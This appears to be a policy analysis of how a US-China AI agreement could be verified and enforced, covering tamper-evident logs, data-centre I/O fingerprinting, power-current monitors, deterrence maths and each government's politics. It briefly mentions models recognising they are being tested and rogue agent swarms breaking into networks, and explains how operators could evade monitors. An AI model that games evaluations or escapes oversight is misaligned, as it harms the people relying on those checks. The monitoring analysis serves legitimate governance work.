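Even a perfectly sealed test shows only how one model performed on one set of questions. *Summary* (2026), from MIRI, an American AI safety institute, says that evaluating what frontier models can do remains difficult. Better hardware cannot correct a badly chosen test or stop a model from recognising that it is being tested.

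### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

In a tamper-evident log, every entry includes the hash of the previous one. If a company alters an old entry, every later hash stops matching. The company could send the other government the latest hash each evening and keep the entries to itself. Organisations that issue security certificates for websites have used public logs of this kind for years.

Such a log would help to settle when a company knew about an incident. Suppose a Chinese developer's agents enter an American network on Monday, and the developer's engineers record it on Tuesday. In a later dispute about the 24-hour deadline, the developer could not move the discovery to Friday without breaking the chain. But the log would only show that nobody had changed the entries after they were made. The engineers could still have recorded something false or left the incident out altogether.

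*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) tries to close part of that gap by recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre. A device on each outside cable would rewrite the parts of the traffic that could carry a hidden message and send data out on a fixed schedule. It would also hash the contents and send only the hashes to the inspectors, while the data centre's operator stored the original data. An optical splitter would give the operator a copy of the signal sent to the inspectors, so that the operator could confirm that nothing else was leaving.

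The inspectors would later pick hashes at random. For each one, the operator would have to send the matching data to a secured computer, which would rerun the work and check it against what the operator had declared. If the operator has misreported a fraction *p* of the records, *k* random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there is.

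The design could still leak a lot of data, because a model's answers can vary slightly for innocent reasons and an operator could hide data in that variation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a data centre with 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits per second this way. At that rate, a file the size of Kimi K3 would take about six and a half days to get out. The device also would not stop secret work inside the data centre, and it would not help if the operator had another way to send out the results. Nobody has built the full device yet, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

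### Visits, satellites and power cables

An inspection would begin with a declaration of the site's chips. Inspectors would count the chips, compare their serial numbers with sales records, look for undeclared cables and return at unpredictable times. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as feasible now, though they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Remote checks are cheaper. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates video tours, in which the auditor directs the person holding the camera, as relatively established. Surprise visits would be difficult in China if its officials arranged them, as they do for end-use visits.

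Visits are useful only if inspectors know where to go. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably find data centres, mainly by their cooling equipment, if they use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same coolers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice if its owner is hiding it.

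Sales records help limit how many chips could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace all but around a million of the rest. That is still a lot, since DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in late 2024 on only 2,048 chips, a cluster far too small for satellites to detect reliably. The best models now take much more computing than V3 did, but a dangerous specialised model might not.

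Inspectors who have found the chips must still work out what the chips are doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a coil around the power cable to measure the current supplied to a chip. A program learned what the current looked like when the chip was idle or answering requests, and raised an alarm when the pattern changed. It caught all 188 attempts to hide training among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

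One false alarm in 8.8 hours would be far too many in a large data centre. If 10,000 chips each had a separate monitor with that error rate, inspectors would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so they would have to look for alarms that occur on many chips at once. Kimpson also found that if an operator secretly trains a model while the program is learning the normal pattern, the program can miss later training without any warning, so inspectors would have to supervise that first recording.

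Companies could instead report their own computing use. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its work, publish every two weeks how much computing went to research and how much to customers, and let an outside auditor check the figures. This would reveal commercially valuable information to competitors. Dean and Larsen say their basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's computing, a company with a million H100s could still hide the work of 60,000.

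People may be the best source of information on compliance in the near term. Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification include whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work, none of which needs new technology. But their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Both Washington and Beijing would also treat an employee who took secrets to a foreign inspector as a possible spy, unless the agreement named a lawful way to report.

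### How much detection is enough

A check can deter cheating without catching every breach. Suppose the two countries deal with each other in repeated rounds of perhaps three months. In every round, each side gets *R* if both comply. A side that cheats without being caught gets *T*, and if the agreement breaks down, each side gets *P*. The other side detects cheating with probability *q* in each round. A government gives the next round a weight of *d*, between 0 and 1, relative to the present one.

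A side that always complies can expect *R* + *dR* + *d*²*R* and so on, which adds up to *R*/(1 − *d*). Call the value of cheating until caught *V*. The cheat gets *T* now. With probability 1 − *q* it stays undetected and faces the same prospects in the next round, and with probability *q* it gets *P* from then on:

*V* = *T* + *d*[(1 − *q*)*V* + *qP*/(1 − *d*)]

Complying is at least as good as cheating if *R*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *V*, which simplifies to:

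*d* · *q* · (*R* − *P*) ≥ (1 − *d*) · (*T* − *R*)

The left side is the expected loss from being caught, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. With *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the required chance of detection is as follows.

| Gain from unnoticed cheating (*T*) | Weight on the next round (*d*) | Lowest *q* that deters cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 13 | 0.9 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 |

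In the first case, complying and cheating are both worth 30 when *q* is one in nine. A modest chance of detection is enough because a patient government has a lot of future benefit to lose. But at that rate cheating would go undetected for nine rounds on average, or more than two years if each round lasts three months. That delay might be tolerable for content labels, but much less so for an irreversible breach, such as the release of a dangerous open-weight model.

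When cheating brings a much larger gain, as a secret lead in cyberattacks might, inspectors need a better than even chance of catching it in every round. Under the sampling formula, if one record in a thousand is false, inspectors would need about 120 random checks per round to reach a detection probability of 0.11 and about 810 to reach 0.56. However, those checks cover only declared data centres. If a hidden site has a 5% chance of discovery, a cheat will use it, and *q* will be 0.05 however many records the inspectors check.

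Several weak checks on the same question can add up to a stronger one. Four independent methods that each have a 20% chance of detecting a violation would together have a 59% chance. This calculation holds only if the methods are independent. If two of them rely on the same corrupted chip, the second does not improve the chance of detection.

In the third case, even certain detection is barely enough to deter cheating, because the government cares half as much about each round as about the one before. Even far-sighted leaders would have a *d* of no more than 0.5 if they thought there was an even chance that the other side would cancel the agreement next round for some unrelated reason. Cheating is also harder to deter when the agreement benefits the two countries less, because they lose less if it breaks down. If that loss were halved, with *P* at 2 instead of 1, the first case would need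 a *q* of 0.22.

### When the assumptions fail

In the model, breakdown is permanent, which is rarely true of US-China relations. The military talks that China cancelled over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan later resumed. If a detected breach instead suspends the agreement for *n* rounds, after which both sides start again, the required *q* is the original figure divided by 1 − *dⁿ*. With a four-round suspension, it rises from 0.11 to 0.32 in the first case. In the second, it would have to be above 1, so even certain detection would not deter cheating. Quick reconciliation is good for the relationship but weakens the deterrent against further violations.

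The model also assumes that both sides interpret the evidence the same way and never accuse an honest party. If an honest side faces a 5% chance of a false accusation in each round, and an accusation ends the agreement, the required *q* in the first case rises to 0.21. Complying is less valuable because the agreement may collapse anyway, after 20 rounds on average. A very sensitive detection method could therefore do more harm than good if it often leads to false accusations.

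Disagreements over evidence are likely. A power reading that resembles AI training could come from a faulty sensor, and an intrusion from Chinese computers could be the work of a criminal renting them. For ambiguous cases, Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for an explanation, then investigating the particular site, demanding a more intrusive check, pausing the computers temporarily, and only then imposing a partial penalty. To decide who is responsible, they would look at who had a duty to report. A cloud company or government that promptly reports a violation on its territory is less likely to be complicit than one that stays silent. This gives an honest government a reason to report early, before the other side has to infer a violation from power readings or satellite images.

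## Whether the two governments want a deal and can carry it out

Checks and penalties are useful only if both governments want an agreement and can carry it out. The two governments worry about many of the same dangers from AI, but each also wants to lead the field. Even if they agreed on terms, they would need companies, legislators and several ministries to put the terms into practice.

### Shared dangers

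Officials and scholars in the two countries cite similar dangers. Bessent wanted to discuss uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to The Express Tribune. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University listed AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control over agents. Leading in AI does not protect a country from any of these dangers. A criminal who uses a model to find a flaw in widely used hospital software can attack hospitals in both countries, whichever country made the model.

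In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. He worries that within six to twelve months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Other experts may find this fear exaggerated, but a botnet of that size would certainly include Chinese computers.

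The two countries' official documents also overlap. *Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) compared more than 40 policy and corporate documents from both and found strong or moderate overlap on several subjects, including the reliability of AI systems and the transparency of algorithms. Engineers could discuss reliability by exchanging test methods. The overlap on transparency is less helpful because the two countries can mean different things by it. Chinese companies file details of some algorithms with the internet regulator, but an American laboratory learns very little from these filings.

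Some Americans also want to talk for competitive reasons. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, called dialogue a matter of "self-preservation" for the United States. Chow reports that Chu asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". That argument may win over sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say as little as possible.

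### The wish to lead

Trump and Xi disagree about how much coordination AI's dangers require. In Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on security risks. Trump acknowledged that AI has harmful elements that need careful management, but he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China also wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. A bilateral deal could avoid that dispute if Beijing did not present it as a first step towards global rules.

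Bessent favours cooperation within limits. In his November speech, quoted by The Straits Times, he said "Our interests will not always coincide" and spoke of reconciling competition with "the responsibilities of leadership". American critics of a deal fear that it would help China catch up. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, calls it "essential" that the United States and its allies stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let the party close the gap. These are strong objections to trading chips or model access for safety promises, but much weaker objections to an incident channel, which gives China neither.

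Amodei wants AI progress to slow and America to keep its lead. Under his plan, AI companies would first let outside evaluators work inside them, then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and finally democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. But he also wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the US and the world", as Lim and Kok report. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips and to crack down on its remote use of data centres abroad. The Commerce Department restricted that remote use nine weeks later.

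China's Commerce Ministry treated the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

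Amodei's position is consistent, because a company with a secure lead can slow down without being overtaken. But it would have Beijing help preserve that lead. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must therefore be ready to back its offer of a mutual deal with a threat.

Beijing might mind second place less if its main aim is to have people use Chinese models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress, describes a Chinese strategy based on cheap open models and their use throughout the economy, especially in factories. By March, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. On this view, China could tolerate a limit on the most powerful models more easily than a limit on publishing weights. It is unclear whether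 China's leaders see it this way, or chose the strategy because they lacked chips.

### Whether holding back is rational

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. Whether this is right depends on how each government ranks the possible outcomes. The numbers below are illustrative, and a higher number means a better outcome for the government choosing.

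| Outcome | If leading matters most | If racing is dangerous even for the winner |
|---|---|---|
| It races and the other holds back | 5 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back and the other races | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a government thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 4*p* on average. If leading matters most to the government, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is always more. In a single round, it would therefore race however much it trusted the other. To hold back, it would need to expect future rounds and have a good chance of detecting cheating.

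If racing is dangerous even for the winner, racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding back is worth 4*p*, so it is better when *p* is above two-thirds. A government that sincerely prefers mutual restraint will therefore still race if it thinks the other side is only 50% likely to hold back. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that a safety pact could do without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. In this example, the brakes would have to raise *p* above two-thirds.

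Trump's reluctance to add guardrails in September suggests that his top priority is leading in AI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the belief, common among American policymakers, that whoever first builds something like artificial general intelligence will win the whole competition. A leader who holds that belief has little reason to accept a slowdown, however good the inspections are.

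Most of the clauses in a possible deal don't require either side to slow down, so they are easier to agree on. James Andrew Lewis, the former negotiator, said at Brookings that arms control doesn't suit AI at this stage, citing the lack of data and the two countries' different views of the risks, according to China Daily. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School thinks an alert system is easily achievable but expects it to do little to reduce competition. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, expects substance "only after mutual trust is built" and would leave sensitive subjects such as distillation and AI weapons for later meetings.

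Chen may overstate how much trust an agreement requires. The United States and China agreed on satellite navigation signals while Congress was restricting most of their cooperation in space. But that agreement didn't require either side to reveal secrets, and a clause on distillation or testing would require more disclosure. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) also reports Chen's view that the two sides may prefer to begin with farm trade, which is easier than AI or chips.

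### How far behind China is

| Estimate | Date in 2026 | How far Chinese models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Intelligence, benchmark scores | Early in the year | About 15% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, benchmark scores | May | About 9% |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | May | About eight months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | July | About six months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, benchmark scores | October | About 3% |

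China Daily reports the Bloomberg figures, the last of which followed DeepSeek's release of V4.1 Flash in September. A gap of 3 percent and a gap of six months could both be true, although the first sounds far smaller. If an American model answers 97 percent of a test's questions correctly and a Chinese model answers 94 percent, the Chinese score is about 3 percent lower, but the Chinese model makes twice as many mistakes. Scores also bunch together when a test becomes too easy for the best models. CAISI's method partly avoids this because it accounts for the difficulty of each task.

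The gap in resources is much wider. Luong cites estimates that four American companies spent at least $350 billion on capital investment in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers. The largest American training run in the paper's comparison used about 33 times as much computation as the largest Chinese one. But Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 matched GPT-5.2 on one overall index in January at a quarter of the price. None of these comparisons includes unreleased models.

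A narrow gap between US and Chinese AI capabilities can make a deal easier. If neither country can hope to pull far ahead, each gives up less by cooperating, and Beijing has less reason to fear that an agreement will keep it in second place. Chinese models that are nearly as capable can also cause nearly as much harm, so Washington gains more from their developers' safety work.

But a narrow gap also makes mistakes more serious. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and both countries agree to a pause. If a Chinese developer secretly kept working at the same speed, it would catch up in six months. In the earlier example with an 11 percent chance of detection every three months, cheating would go unnoticed for more than two years on average. With a three-year lead, Washington could wait that long and still be ahead. Beijing would have the same worry about American laboratories, and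 a country that expects to take the lead within a year has little reason to pause.

Amodei believes progress has sped up drastically since the summer because AI now helps build the next generation of AI. If so, a six-month lead represents more progress than it did a year ago. Both governments might then have more reason to pause but find it harder to do so.

### What an American president can promise

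The president can choose among several forms of agreement.

| Form | Who must approve it | Binding under international law? |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators present | Yes |
| Agreement approved by Congress | The president and a majority of each house | Yes |
| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | The president | Yes |
| Political commitment | The president or another official | No |

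The September texts on AI look like political commitments, as does the 2015 promise on commercial hacking. Such commitments are the quickest kind of agreement to make but also the easiest to abandon. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was one, and Trump left it in 2018 without asking Congress, as Chinese negotiators know. A treaty would be harder to abandon, but it would need 67 votes with all 100 senators present, and a deal with China is very unlikely to get them.

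Signing an agreement also does not give the president new powers over American companies. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that even a ratified treaty may need a further law before American courts will enforce it. The president can carry out some clauses with existing powers. For example, the Commerce Department could give notice before it restricts a model, and NIST could publish a format for agent identifiers. A clause that required Anthropic to serve Chinese hospitals would need the company's consent or a new law.

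Washington's main weakness is that the companies have most of the information. In June, Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which the government could see top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not require licensing. Lawfare's October analysis argues that the order, together with the export order against Anthropic that month and a limited release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, amounts to a licensing system in practice. If that is right, Washington has considerable influence over releases. But early access to models would not have revealed the Hugging Face break-in. Companies might also share less if they expected the government to pass their information to Beijing.

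The US government could get the facts sooner by requiring developers to report them. In October 2023, Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, but a president could issue a similar one. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days, which is too slow for a 24-hour international notice.

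Anthropic has also committed to the first step of Amodei's plan. It will give a team from an independent evaluator, such as METR, access similar to an employee's, and the team will check the company's safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. Embedded evaluators might learn of an escaped agent within hours. They would be more useful to a US-China agreement if every frontier company had them and the law specified whom they should notify.

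The US government currently has few options between waiting for companies to act and issuing an emergency order. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) makes this complaint about the June order, which took two models offline for 18 days. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) finds that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with AI.

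### The new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. They will be able to hold hearings, demand documents from companies and attach conditions to spending. Many voters would support stricter rules. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an AP-NORC poll from early October, which found that 64 percent of Americans think AI is developing too fast and 8 percent think it is developing too slowly. But Trump can veto a bill, and an override needs two-thirds of each house.

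The new Congress could help a deal by requiring companies to report incidents, which would let Washington keep promises it cannot safely make today. It could also block concessions to China, since members of both parties are pressing for a tougher line. In November a senator introduced a bill to revoke China's normal trade status, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Wong (2026), in *Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen with little left to trade*, argues that a president can no longer use technology policy flexibly. This is slightly overstated, because Trump approved H200 sales in late 2025 without a vote in Congress. But Congress has limited presidents' choices before, when it ended American satellite launches in China and restricted NASA's work with Chinese partners.

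Congress can make an agreement politically damaging even without passing a law. Since 2023 the executive branch has had to report important non-binding agreements to Congress as well as binding ones. If Trump signed a detailed AI text, critics could read it and question officials about it in public. They would have little to attack in a text as vague as September's, which may be one reason to keep an agreement vague.

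### Who can commit China

On the Chinese side, no single ministry can carry out all the clauses.

| Body | What it controls | What it could promise |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | Diplomatic contacts and official statements | A contact point and formal notices |
| Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) | Export controls and much of the trade talks | Notice of export limits, and licences for transfers |
| Cyberspace Administration | Public AI services, content rules and some data exports | Incident reports from companies, and recognition of foreign labels |
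| Vice Premier He Lifeng's economic channel | Talks with Bessent on trade and investment | A package that several economic ministries carry out |

Other clauses would require action by other Chinese bodies. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology receives reports of software flaws, and the armed forces answer to a military commission that Xi chairs. He Lifeng is a member of the Communist Party's Politburo and outranks the ministers he coordinates, so he can probably settle a dispute between two economic ministries, but he cannot give orders to the military. A clause on human control of weapons would therefore need Xi's personal approval, as would any alert about an accident in a military system.

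Sun Chenghao acknowledges that communication about AI may require coordination among several departments. In October, the foreign ministry referred a question about the first dialogue meeting to another department, which suggests that the ministry was not in charge. The WAPI dispute shows what can go wrong if departments don't act together. After China suspended requirements in trade talks, one ministry brought much of them back through phone licences. American negotiators should ask which office will carry out each clause and ask for that office to attend the talks.

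Once Xi has decided, Beijing can act faster than Washington. China's legislature does not block agreements that the party leadership supports, and the Cyberspace Administration can instruct companies without waiting for a new law. Kyle Chan of Brookings values even limited official talks because they show a "green light from the top". But this concentration of power also makes an agreement depend on a few people. The party is due to hold its next congress in autumn 2027, when He Lifeng will be 72 and may well retire. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in power, but a lasting agreement would have to work after both men have left office.

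Chinese secrecy and data laws could slow an incident notice. A 2024 revision of the state secrets law extended protection to "work secrets", information that is not a state secret but could cause harm if an official body leaked it. The 2023 revision of the counter-espionage law covers documents and data "related to national security and interests", a phrase with no clear limit. A company also needs a security assessment before it exports data that the authorities classify as important.

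An engineer in Hangzhou whose agents had entered an American network would therefore have good reason to get senior approval before telling a foreign counterpart anything. If approval took three days, China would miss a 24-hour deadline without intending to. Beijing could avoid this by deciding in advance which facts the incident office may always send. American law creates a similar but smaller problem, because officials cannot share classified information and export controls cover some technical explanations.

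### Tariffs, rare earths and AI

Bessent and He Lifeng discuss AI in the same channel as tariffs, so a quarrel over trade can easily interrupt the work on AI. Trump and Xi agreed to the current trade truce when they met in South Korea in 2025. Trump lowered tariffs, and China agreed to act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl, buy soybeans again and pause some export controls on rare earths, metals that carmakers and chipmakers need. In September the two governments extended the truce, but only to 10 January.

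| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-December 2026 | Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami |
| Early January 2027 | The new Congress sits |
| 10 January | The trade truce expires |
| 17 February | Data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies above the new threshold need a licence |

In *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026), Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies says the main issue is what it would take to extend the truce beyond January. He thinks the two leaders may negotiate up to the deadline. AsiaOne reports that China is on track to buy the soybeans it promised for 2026, but has made only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases, and that its rare-earth shipments remain far below their earlier level.

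The delays are partly deliberate, according to Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official now at a Beijing think tank. He told Reuters that the Chinese have learned their lesson and "won't fulfil their side of a promise all at once". Holding something back gives Beijing leverage if Washington becomes tougher. Under an AI agreement, Beijing might set up the incident channel but delay naming its experts until it saw what happened to chip controls. Washington could likewise delay giving notice of model restrictions.

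An AI clause could fail this way without either side renouncing it. Suppose the truce lapses on 10 January, Washington raises tariffs and MOFCOM stops approving rare-earth licences. He Lifeng might then cancel a meeting where officials were going to agree on what counts as a serious incident. The September promise would still stand, but officials would not have finished the definition or tested the line.

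Beijing could suspend AI talks over an unrelated dispute, as it has done with other talks. In August 2022 it suspended climate and military talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan.

November was more encouraging, because Xi still met Trump two days after China's Commerce Ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction" with the new chip rule. A harder test may come soon. The Trump administration is considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, and Beijing has promised to retaliate against such measures.

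Linking AI to trade can also help, because several AI clauses favour one side and tariff cuts or licences could compensate the other. Washington could instead threaten to restrict trade, but threats carry more risk. In April 2025 Washington raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 percent, and Beijing began requiring licences for rare earth exports, a rule that threatened production at American factories. Within weeks, the two governments agreed to back down. Because China can hurt American industry in return, Washington might限 have to drop any new trade restrictions without getting the limits on AI it wanted.

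Trade promises are not always reliable, either. In the "Phase One" deal of January 2020, China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American exports over two years. The economist Chad Bown later calculated that it had bought only 58 percent of the total it had committed to. If Washington accepted a similar promise in return for an AI concession, it would be wise to deliver the concession in stages.
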